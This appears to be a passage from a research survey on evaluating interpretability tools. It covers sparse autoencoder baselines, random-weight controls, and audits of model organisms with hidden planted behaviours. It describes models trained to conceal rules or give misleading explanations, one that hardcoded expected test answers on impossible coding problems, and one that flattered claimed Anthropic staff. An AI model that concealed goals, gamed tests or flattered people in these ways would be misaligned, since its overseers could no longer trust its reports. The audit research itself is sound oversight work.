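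In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) built a control by training complete SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The activations of such a model can't contain learned concepts. Yet for the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the SAE features got interpretability scores similar to those from the trained version. When the researchers instead fed the trained model fresh random noise for every token, the scores fell almost to chance.

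The likely explanation is that even a random network gives the same word a similar representation each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word and another language model can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues did find that features from random models mostly responded to one token or a few, while features from later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. The trained models probably contained more abstract features, but researchers could not have learned this from the average interpretability score.

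Researchers also use random controls when testing whether SAEs find the same features each time they are trained. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every reproducibility score with the score of a random set of directions. In some experiments with limited compute, the SAEs seemed to have finished learning to reconstruct the activations, but the similarity of their feature directions was within 1.5% of the random level.

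### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them, in varying amounts. The SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. The researchers counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

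In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, which many researchers would take as a fairly good result, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

The recovered features were mostly the common ones. With the frequencies the researchers used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An SAE can therefore rebuild much of the data while missing nearly all the rare features. This would matter in a safety audit, where the feature of interest might be active only when a rare trigger appears.

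Unequal frequencies are only part of the explanation. When every feature was equally common, one type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations from the wrong directions, and its design can greatly affect how many features it recovers.

The finding that SAEs recover 7 to 9% of features can't be assumed to hold for language models, because the artificial features were independent of each other and nobody knows whether a language model's activations are sums of this kind at all. TopK also lost its advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions performed nearly as well as the trained one. But explained variance failed to detect missing features even in this easy artificial case, so it can't be trusted to detect them in a harder one.

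### Simple rivals for detecting a concept

Random controls test whether a score means anything. Someone who just wants to detect lies or insecure code cares more about whether an SAE does this better than a simpler tool.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined this with 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one statement followed from another. They trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B using five standard methods, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours, and tried ten settings for each method. For the SAE probes, they first converted the activations into SAE features and kept the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

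The study compared two hypothetical practitioners who each used separate validation data to pick the best method for each dataset. Only one of them could choose an SAE probe. The study used this comparison instead of simply counting which probe won on the test data because, with enough SAE variants, one would often win by luck. The design resembles the experiment in which Yang and colleagues added neural scores to a strong search system, since both test what a new method adds to a toolkit that is already good.

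With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs brought no average improvement when data were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong, although the researchers had expected them to help more in these cases. SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one dataset, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best single feature ranked a text with the phrase above one without it 99% of the time in English, but only 64% after translation into French.

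One experiment closely repeats the history of search baselines. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token, and their SAE probes had beaten the baselines 2.2% of the time. When they let the SAE probes use every token, the win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they added an ordinary probe that could also use every token, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from giving the SAE probes more information than the baselines.

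Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that SAE probes might become competitive with more work. They compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant.

### Simple rivals for steering a model

Researchers also use SAEs to *steer* a model, which means changing its activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests both detection and steering on 500 concepts. A language model wrote the training and test texts for detection. For steering, each method had to bring a concept into the answer to an unrelated request. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request, and writing fluently.

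The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c). For example, ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a method gets no credit for mentioning the concept in an answer that ignores the request.

| Method | Detection (chance is 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
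| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is one of the simplest white-box methods. It takes the average activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It did better than the SAE on both tasks. A bag of words, which counts the words in a text and doesn't use the language model at all, detected concepts about as well as the better of the two SAE versions. This result may be due as much to the benchmark as to the SAEs, since texts that a language model writes to order may contain words that make the concept easy to detect.

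The two SAE rows differ only in how the researchers chose the feature. Choosing it with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many features that matched a concept well must have had poor descriptions or been passed over for features with misleading ones. Search researchers would call AxBench's first SAE entry badly tuned. However, better selection did not improve steering.

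Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench also underrated SAEs at steering. They matched features to the tags users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these changes, SAE steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but remained behind prompting.

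The improvement over AxBench's SAE scores is large, but the comparison with LoRA has a familiar weakness, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Their new labels were simpler, and prompting also scored higher on them, so LoRA might have too. They also tested only concepts for which they had found a well-matched feature, while AxBench's other methods had to handle every concept they were given. The study is good evidence that AxBench used SAEs poorly, but showing that SAEs equal LoRA would require running both on the same concepts.

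Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting can seem an unfair rival, because developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether a feature affects the model's behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who wants to control a model and can simply write a prompt.

### Raw neurons and random circuits in MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with fixed data, a private test set and two public leaderboards. One part tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate result. For example, the researchers suppose that a model answering a multiple-choice question first computes the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position.

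The test is to run the model on one multiple-choice question and replace some of its activations with those from a second question, whose correct answer is in a different position. If the correct answer is third in the original question and first in the second, a successful swap makes the model give the letter of the original question's first option. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted result.

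The comparison between SAE features and raw neurons (the individual numbers in the activations) is unusually clean because the same procedure used training examples to learn which units to swap in both cases. A third method, distributed alignment search, used the examples to learn new directions. As a control, the researchers swapped all the activations at one point in the model. The table gives averages over layers.

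| What the researchers swapped | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Answer position, Llama-3.1 | A city's continent, Gemma-2 | A city's continent, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned with supervision | 76 | 74 | 75 | 75 |
| Selected raw neurons | 63 | 69 | 66 | 68 |
| Selected SAE features | 54 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| All activations at that point | 43 | 47 | 48 | 53 |

SAE features did no better than raw neurons, even though SAEs are mainly meant to find more meaningful units. The supervised method was best in most cases, which is unsurprising because it could fit its directions to the task. Mueller and colleagues did not tune any of the methods exhaustively, so the sizes of the gaps may change.

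Every method did badly at finding the "carry" in two-digit addition. The methods may have failed, or the models may not add by carrying. A search researcher can check that a relevant document exists before concluding that a system missed it, but nobody could check whether these models computed a carry.

The other part of MIB, which tests methods for finding the circuit a model uses for a task, has encouraging results for interpretability. The researchers keep only the connections in a proposed circuit, overwrite the rest, and measure how far the model's behaviour departs from normal across many circuit sizes. A perfect score is zero. When Llama-3.1 had to complete a sentence with the right name, random circuits scored 0.74 and the best methods scored 0.01. The leading methods also beat random circuits by wide margins on arithmetic and science questions.

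The random control was useful here because it showed that one published method, information flow routes, did worse than random circuits in 3 of 11 combinations of model and task. This method scores connections by the similarity of activations and does not test what happens when a connection is cut.

### Discovering concepts that nobody has named

The main defence of SAEs is that these tests measure the wrong thing. With a probe or a difference in means, someone has to think of the concept first, whereas researchers can look through an SAE's features for concepts they didn't expect. Wu and colleagues agree that this difference is real and suggest that the two approaches could complement each other.

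A simple rival that reproduces a discovery with hindsight would not necessarily have led anyone to make it. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, found an SAE feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but was often active on sentences that a well-known dataset labelled as grammatical. Many of those labels turned out to be wrong. The researchers later found that logistic regression flagged mislabelled sentences too, and they count this against SAEs, but by then they knew what to look for.

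Still, this is an argument for a different test, and it does not yet show that SAEs would pass. The random controls make the defence harder to accept without such evidence, because frozen SAEs also produced features with sensible descriptions, such as words for kindness or expressions about future deadlines. A researcher browsing such a list could easily think it showed the model's concepts. Most of the SAEs also missed the rare features in the artificial data, which may be the ones a researcher looking for the unexpected most needs to find.

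A fair test would give investigators a model with something hidden in it, without telling them what to look for. Different investigators would get a trained SAE, a frozen SAE, or simple tools such as clustering. AuditBench comes closer to this than AxBench or MIB because its investigators don't know which behaviour was planted.

### Whether the weak-baseline lesson applies

The lesson applies fully to tasks with known labels, because researchers can score very different methods on the same examples, and public models and SAEs let others repeat the comparison. When Kantamneni and colleagues strengthened the baseline, the new method's advantage shrank, as had happened in search. Poor tuning can also hurt the method a study criticises, as AxBench's choice of SAE features hurt SAEs, so researchers need to tune the new method as carefully as its rivals.

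Tuning helps only if a higher score means a better method, and the interpretability score is a doubtful guide for claims about the quality of the features themselves. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs and ranked them by interpretability and by steering performance. Kendall's tau between the rankings was about 0.30, which means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers kept only the features that were best for steering, the relationship disappeared.

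A team could therefore tune every SAE thoroughly for interpretability and still pick the wrong one for its purpose. Random controls can show that a score is too easy to reach, but they can't provide a better one. Researchers who want to use SAEs for discovery first need an agreed way to score discoveries, because without one, no baseline can show whether an SAE helps researchers make them.

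## Whether access to a model's internals beats questioning the model

In an audit for a planted behaviour, an investigator who can read the model's activations can almost always question the model too. A white-box tool therefore has to beat the best method that uses only inputs and outputs.

Search researchers had little need to compare examining a system's internals with testing its outputs. TREC scores the ranked lists that systems return, and assessors can judge those lists without knowing how a system works. Auditing a model's internals requires its weights, more computing than questioning it, and someone who can interpret the results. A company may also not want to share its weights with an outside auditor. The extra work is worthwhile only if it finds something that questioning would have missed.

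### The elicitation confounder

Suppose a model that advises on car purchases has a hidden preference for cheap cars. An investigator with an SAE notices features about low prices, asks follow-up questions and identifies the preference in 60% of attempts. A second investigator, who has only a chat window, identifies it in 35%. A third, also without an SAE, writes "Yes, because" at the start of the model's answer, lets the model finish the sentence, and identifies the preference in 60% of attempts. The first investigator's 25-point lead over the second therefore came from asking better questions, which the SAE suggested but which weren't possible only with an SAE.

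Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the *elicitation confounder* in *Pando*. To rule it out, researchers need a budget-matched comparison, in which the investigator without the white-box tool has the same resources and uses the best black-box method available. The budget could be the number of questions, the investigator's working time or the money spent, and this choice can change which investigator does better.

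Earlier work ran into the same problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines tools in which one language model describes another's activations in words. On some existing tests, the descriptions seemed to add nothing to what the describing model could infer from the input text. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studies models that keep a secret, such as a word they must not say. When auditors asked about the secret directly, white-box tools did better than ordinary questioning, but prefilling did better still. A model can refuse a direct question without computing anything about the secret, in which case its activations contain no information about it.

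### Pando's hidden rules

Zhong and colleagues designed Pando to control what questioning can reveal. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes-or-no questions according to hidden rules. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts about a car, such as its price, brand and horsepower, and says whether to buy it. Each rule depends on one to four of the facts. A two-fact rule might be to buy a used car below $30,000 or a new one below $50,000.

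A third of the models give a truthful reason for their answers when prompted. Another third never learned to give reasons, and the rest confidently cite facts that their rule doesn't use.

Each audit starts with the model's answers to ten randomly chosen inputs. GPT-5.1 reads these examples and the output of at most one tool, then writes a rule to explain the model's answers. GPT-4.1 uses that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs, and the score is the percentage it predicts correctly. White-box tools run on the same ten inputs, so every audit uses the same number of questions.

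Two of the white-box tools use gradients. The plain version calculates how much a slight change to each part of the input would shift the model's preference between yes and no, then adds up the results for each fact. RelP refines this by using a modified calculation to trace the preference back through the network.

| What the auditor received | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
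|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Examples and plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Examples and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Examples only, given to a decision-tree program | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When explanations were absent or misleading, the gradient methods gained about 3 to 5 points over the ten examples alone. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any condition. When explanations were truthful, asking the model for one worked best.

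The gains look smaller against stronger baselines. For models without explanations, prompting for a reason still helped a little, and RelP's lead over that method is 3.3 points instead of 4.7. The program in the last row of the table is a bigger problem for the white-box tools. It generates many possible decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples, and takes a vote among them. It doesn't use the model's internals, yet it came within 0.2 points of RelP when explanations were misleading. The program has an unfair advantage because it was built for rules that are decision trees, and a real auditor would not know the rule's form. Still, its score shows that GPT-5.1 could have learned more from the ten examples.

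RelP was much better at showing which facts mattered. Zhong and colleagues measured this with F1, which falls if the auditor names wrong facts or leaves out right ones. For models without explanations, RelP raised F1 from 61.6 to 78.4. An auditor who knew the right facts didn't always predict well, because the auditor also had to work out the thresholds. When rules used four facts, the auditor predicted only 57 to 61% of answers correctly, whichever method was used.

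The researchers also examined why the other tools failed. In the car scenario, they measured how much each tool's scores for a fact depended on whether the fact was in the rule, after controlling for which fact it was and its value. Whether the fact was in the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores but only 2% in those of the logit lens, which reads off the words that a middle layer of the model would predict. Almost half of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which fact was being scored. The logit lens could detect that the model had read about a brand, but not whether the brand affected the decision.

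Pando's results also depend on its limit of ten examples. With only three, RelP led by about 10 points, and the gaps narrowed with more examples. Reading the internals was thus partly a substitute for asking more questions, which may take less work. The auditors also couldn't choose their questions. A person would probably change one fact at a time to see which ones mattered, and Zhong and colleagues name this kind of questioning as the next thing to test.

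### A limit on what internals can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much a white-box tool can improve an ideal auditor's predictions:

Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

- D is the set of questions already asked, with the model's answers.
- V is the explanation that the auditor got from the model.
- W is the output of the white-box tool.
- X is a new input, and Y is the model's yes-or-no answer to it.
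- Acc\* is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets, along with X.
- I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X.

In the proof, an ideal auditor always guesses the more likely answer. If the auditor thinks the chance of a yes is p, the guess is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. Seeing W changes p to p′, so accuracy rises by at most the average of |p′ − p|. Pinsker's inequality limits that average to the square root of half the information that W provides.

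If a truthful explanation already lets an ideal auditor predict exactly what the model will do, the information term is zero and no white-box tool can help that auditor. If W provides 0.02 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

However, the limit does not apply to a real auditor such as GPT-5.1. A tool can raise such an auditor's score without adding information, by drawing attention to a pattern already in the ten examples. The decision-tree program's results suggest that this could explain part of RelP's gain. To separate this effect from the effect of new information, researchers would have to estimate the information term itself or find a black-box auditor close to the ideal.

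The formula measures what W adds for an auditor who already has V, but Pando's main comparison gave each auditor either the explanation or a white-box output, never both. The comparison therefore shows that a truthful explanation is more useful than RelP, but not whether RelP would have helped an auditor who also had the explanation.

### AuditBench and its baseline

AuditBench is closer to a real audit than Pando, because the investigator can ask the model anything. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 tool configurations on their 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited every model 16 times with each configuration. When it could only chat with the model, it identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

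Simple black-box tools, such as prefilling, made almost no difference. The best three configurations were *scaffolded* versions of the same tools, in which a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the answers. The most successful, at 58.0%, was scaffolded text completion, in which the model continues the beginning of a text without the usual chat format.

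White-box tools helped only on some types of model. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations, and some in each half resisted disclosing it more strongly than others. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the less resistant document-trained models. The rate stayed at about 34% on the less resistant conversation-trained models and fell by almost 4 points on the more resistant models of both kinds.

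A gain of nearly 7 points over the chat window is respectable, but scaffolded text completion, a stronger baseline, succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the same document-trained models. Comparing SAEs only with the chat window can make them look misleadingly successful. On one of these models, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with a chat window and in 8 with an SAE, but in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion.

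AuditBench includes a model that gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find this behaviour, although they might be expected to do better than questioning when a behaviour appears only in rare circumstances, since an investigator may never ask the right question. Scaffolded user sampling, which has the model write the user's side of a conversation, did help. The model produced users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the less resistant models.

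These results do not settle whether questioning is better than reading the internals, because the budgets were unequal. Each investigator could write up to 25,000 tokens, but tool outputs did not count towards this limit. One call to a scaffolded tool could return 100 answers, while an investigator with a chat window had to ask its questions one by one. The SAE tool always covered the same 50 general prompts. Some of the 22.5-point gain from scaffolding may come from asking more questions.

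Poor tuning may also have weakened the white-box tools' results. Honesty steering, which is meant to make the model's answers more honest, made results worse in AuditBench, with an overall success rate of 22.3%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version with a different steering method and new examples for finding the honest direction. On the document-trained models, this version succeeded in about 83 to 91% of runs, compared with 35 to 39% for the original tool and 42 to 44% without steering. That made it about as good as scaffolded text completion. The test did not include the conversation-trained models, on which most tools had struggled. Still, the result shows that AuditBench's ranking of white-box and black-box tools depends heavily on who built the tools.

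### From a tool's output to the right guess

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested their tools without an investigator. They ran each tool on fixed prompts and gave the output to a language model, which made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another test, a model that knew the behaviour judged whether at least a tenth of the outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the investigator. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

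This is partly because the investigator didn't use its tools enough. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have used anyway.

Other tools distracted the investigator. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Petri is an automated auditor that runs a model through prepared scenarios. Investigators that had read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with only a chat window, and missed behaviours they would normally have found.

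The investigator did not always guess correctly, even with good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE tool gave a strong clue by listing features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding.

The search agents in the Pi-Serini experiment had a similar problem because their search results contained many needed documents that they never opened. In both cases, scoring the tool alone is not enough to judge the final result. Search researchers can at least count how many needed documents the agents opened, but it is harder to tell how much of a clue an investigator has used.

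Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards. A stand-alone score can't replace hundreds of audits, but it takes much less work and is still useful for finding out whether a tool gives any evidence at all.

### How training changes the result

Pando and AuditBench both use model organisms, so their results may depend on how the researchers planted the behaviours. AuditBench provides some evidence of this. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. But the models may also have differed in how strongly they showed the behaviours, and a stronger behaviour is easier to find.

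Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this. They planted three harmless habits in small models: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They trained each habit into models with seven methods, adjusting the training until the models showed it about equally often. They then applied white-box tools to the models' activations on unrelated prompts.

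The results varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed from one habit to another. One tool was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led an investigator to the right habit 41.1% of the time on average. When the researchers trained further models on the outputs of the first ones, the new models showed the habits about as often, but the investigator's success rate with the oracle fell to 16.3%. Chance differences between training runs are an unlikely explanation, because changing the order of the training data made little difference. The researchers checked this only for the cake habit.

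This study also contains a success for white-box tools. The activation oracle often found the models' habits, while an investigator who saw only their ordinary answers to unrelated prompts learned almost nothing about most of them. However, an investigator who could choose the topics might soon have asked about food. The white-box tools also had the original model for comparison and generally did worse without it. An auditor of a commercial model may not have access to the original.

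A search system's score varies from query to query, so researchers average over 50 or more queries. Szablewski and colleagues similarly recommend that audits use several training methods for each behaviour. It is hard to know which methods to include, because nobody has a representative sample of the ways in which models acquire hidden faults, whereas search researchers can draw their queries from what people actually search for. An average over seven training methods is more reliable than a result from one, but all seven may be unlike the ways faults arise in practice.

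Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models that had no explanations. These models scored 86% as high as the original Gemma on a test of general conversation. One of them produced nothing when prompted for a reason. A version retrained on the same rule did respond, and the audit went better. Silence is intended in this condition of Pando, but a model in ordinary use would usually say something, so the condition may underestimate what questioning can achieve.

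The damage also affected white-box tools. Across the 80 models, the logit lens tended to improve most where retraining had restored the most general ability. Wang and colleagues then audited 163 medical models with a planted bias about patients' race, sex or age. All three white-box tools they tried helped with the racial bias, but steering made audits of the age bias slightly worse. Questioning worked best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias. These are correlations, and their direction sometimes varied with the type of bias. Audits of models closer to the original revealed more about the racial bias but less about the sex bias.

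### Behaviours that nobody planted

The more important question is whether findings about planted behaviours hold for behaviours that arise on their own. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested white-box tools on thousands of oddities they found in ordinary models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function adds the two numbers so that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the error only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled it.

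An experiment like this gives a correct answer without anyone planting a behaviour. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to a prompt would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. In the baseline condition, it saw only the conversation. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an SAE, or a tool that describes activations in prose.

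None of the tools helped the predictor, which was scored on how often it gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the differences from the baseline ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across all settings tested, and none was statistically significant. Results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help. Poor tuning is therefore a less convincing explanation for these results than it was for AuditBench's.

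Karvonen and colleagues plausibly explain why similar tools had succeeded on planted behaviours. A model with a planted secret often has a concept in its activations that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't fit. In the randomNum case, the cause was visible in the prompt. The tools usually detected both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever that one caused the other. The prose descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

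They also tested the claim that white-box tools are good at suggesting explanations nobody has thought of. Such claims had lacked a black-box baseline. They took four published cases in which researchers had used the prose tool to find the cause of a strange behaviour, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five guesses at the cause. For every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. However, the test covered very few cases, and the researchers who wrote the descriptions knew the answers.

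The negative result covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradient methods, the ones that worked in Pando. They also excluded tools that change activations, because a predictor could have used them to approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. And they selected behaviours that a change to the prompt could explain, which an auditor can study without white-box tools by changing the prompt and looking at the result. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes models that withhold facts about sensitive subjects as another source of unplanted cases.

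Companies also use white-box tools on questions that changing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. If a tool fails where researchers can check the answer, it deserves less trust on these questions. But the same is true of the model's own explanations, and no audit has yet scored the tools or the explanations on a case where the answer was unknown.

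## Relevance judgments compared with missing ground truth

One objection to applying lessons from search to interpretability is that nobody has a list of the features or computations inside a language model. Search researchers know which documents answer a query, so they can score BM25 and a new method against the same correct answers. On this view, interpretability researchers can't tell a well-tuned baseline from a badly tuned one without such a list, so they can't act on advice about baselines or on most of the other lessons from search.

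The objection is right about interpretability, at least for ordinary models in which nobody has planted anything. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that a language model's true features are unknown, so researchers have to compare SAEs by indirect measures. But the objection is wrong about search, because a relevance judgment records one assessor's opinion of a document, and a second assessor would often disagree.

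### How often assessors disagree

NIST tested the effect of this disagreement on TREC-4, a collection from the mid-1990s. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) reports the results. The assessor who had written a query judged its documents first. Two other assessors then judged a sample of at most 200 documents that the first assessor had called relevant and 200 that the first had rejected. According to NIST, 14 assessors took part.

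A common measure of agreement is *overlap*, the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. If two assessors each pick 10 documents and have 6 in common, they have picked 14 between them, so the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. Overlap ignores documents that both assessors reject, which makes sense because there are so many of them. On TREC-4, the query's author and one of the other assessors agreed on about 91% of the pool, but nearly all of that agreement was on documents that both rejected.

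Later papers quote several different overlap figures for this study, because they measure different things.

| Overlap | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.42 and 0.49 | The query's author and each of the two other TREC-4 assessors, on the sampled documents |
| 0.30 and 0.35 | The same two pairs, estimated for the whole pool |
| 0.30 | Probably all three TREC-4 assessors together, on the sampled documents |
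| 0.33 | TREC-6, with second judgments from a team at the University of Waterloo |

*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) explains the gap between the first two rows. The sample contained about 91% of the documents that the query's author had judged relevant but only 14% of the others, so it left out most of the documents that only the second assessor would have judged relevant. The third figure is the low end of a range in *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012). On any of these measures, assessors agreed on fewer than half of the documents that at least one of them judged relevant.

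Yet the rankings of search systems hardly changed. Voorhees built many complete sets of judgments by choosing one of the three assessors for each of 48 queries, then ranked the TREC-4 systems with each set. NIST reports a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between these rankings. The main task had 33 systems that searched the full collection, which makes 528 pairs, and a tau of 0.938 means that two rankings order only about 16 of those pairs differently. NIST found similar results with other queries, scores and kinds of assessor. In question answering, *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* reports an average tau of 0.956 between rankings based on one judge and rankings based on a panel of three.

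Some other experiments found less stability. In *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), second assessors judged 28 query-language combinations. Tau was above 0.82 for Chinese documents on every score but fell to about 0.62 on one of the main scores for another language. The organisers attribute part of this drop to the small number of queries. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) compared eight sets of judgments for one web task, and the two that agreed least had a tau of 0.733. Those two sets still rank the systems in a fairly similar order, but a researcher could not rely on that order to show that a new system narrowly beats an old one.

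### Why the order usually survives

Suppose two systems return the same four documents. System X ranks them A, B, C, D, and System Y ranks them C, A, D, B. Three judges each consider exactly two of the documents relevant, and the systems are scored by average precision.

| Judge | Relevant documents | Overlap with the first judge | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A and B | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
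| Second | A and D | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Third | A and C | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

For the second judge, System X has relevant documents at ranks 1 and 4, so it scores (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. Both systems' scores differ from those under the first judge, but X still scores higher. With the third judge, Y scores higher. The second and third judges disagree with the first to exactly the same extent, so overlap alone can't show whether a ranking would stay the same with a different judge. That depends on whether the disputed documents help one system more than the other.

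Most such reversals cancel out over the dozens of queries in a test collection. Suppose X leads by 0.05 on average, and a new judge typically raises or lowers that lead by 0.20 on any one query. Over 50 queries, the average lead typically changes by only about 0.20/√50, or 0.03, so X will probably stay ahead. If X led by only 0.01, a new judge could easily reverse the order.

This calculation assumes that the changes are as likely to help X as Y. If the new judges all prefer the kind of document that Y finds, and this raises Y's score by an average of 0.06 per query, Y will win however many queries the researchers add. More queries reduce the effect of random disagreement between judges, but not the effect of a preference they share.

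### A collection with shorter queries and finer grades

The collections in the older studies gave assessors a written description of what each searcher wanted, which many newer collections lack. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) therefore repeated Voorhees's experiment on a popular collection from TREC 2019. It has 43 queries from the search engine Bing, short passages instead of full articles, and four grades of relevance from 0 to 3. For each query, two annotators from a group of eight search researchers judged passages again.

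They often understood a query differently. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both wanted the distance from the airport to the city, but one gave partial credit to passages about the cost of the trip, while the other wanted at least the airport's location relative to Paris.

The overlap was 0.15 when only identical grades on the four-point scale counted, far lower than on TREC-4. When Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant, the overlap rose to between 0.45 and 0.48, about the same as in the older study. The two new annotators agreed much more with each other, at 0.71 to 0.89, so they probably disagreed with the original assessors partly because the two groups worked under different conditions.

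System rankings were again stable, with a tau of 0.897 when the researchers mixed old and new judgments and 0.879 when they used only new ones. For comparison, Parry and colleagues list Voorhees's tau as 0.890, not 0.938. They probably took the 0.890 from her TREC-6 experiment.

The score in this study was nDCG@10, which stands for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. It adds up the grades of the results, giving less weight to those further down:

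DCG = grade₁ / log₂2 + grade₂ / log₂3 + grade₃ / log₂4 + …

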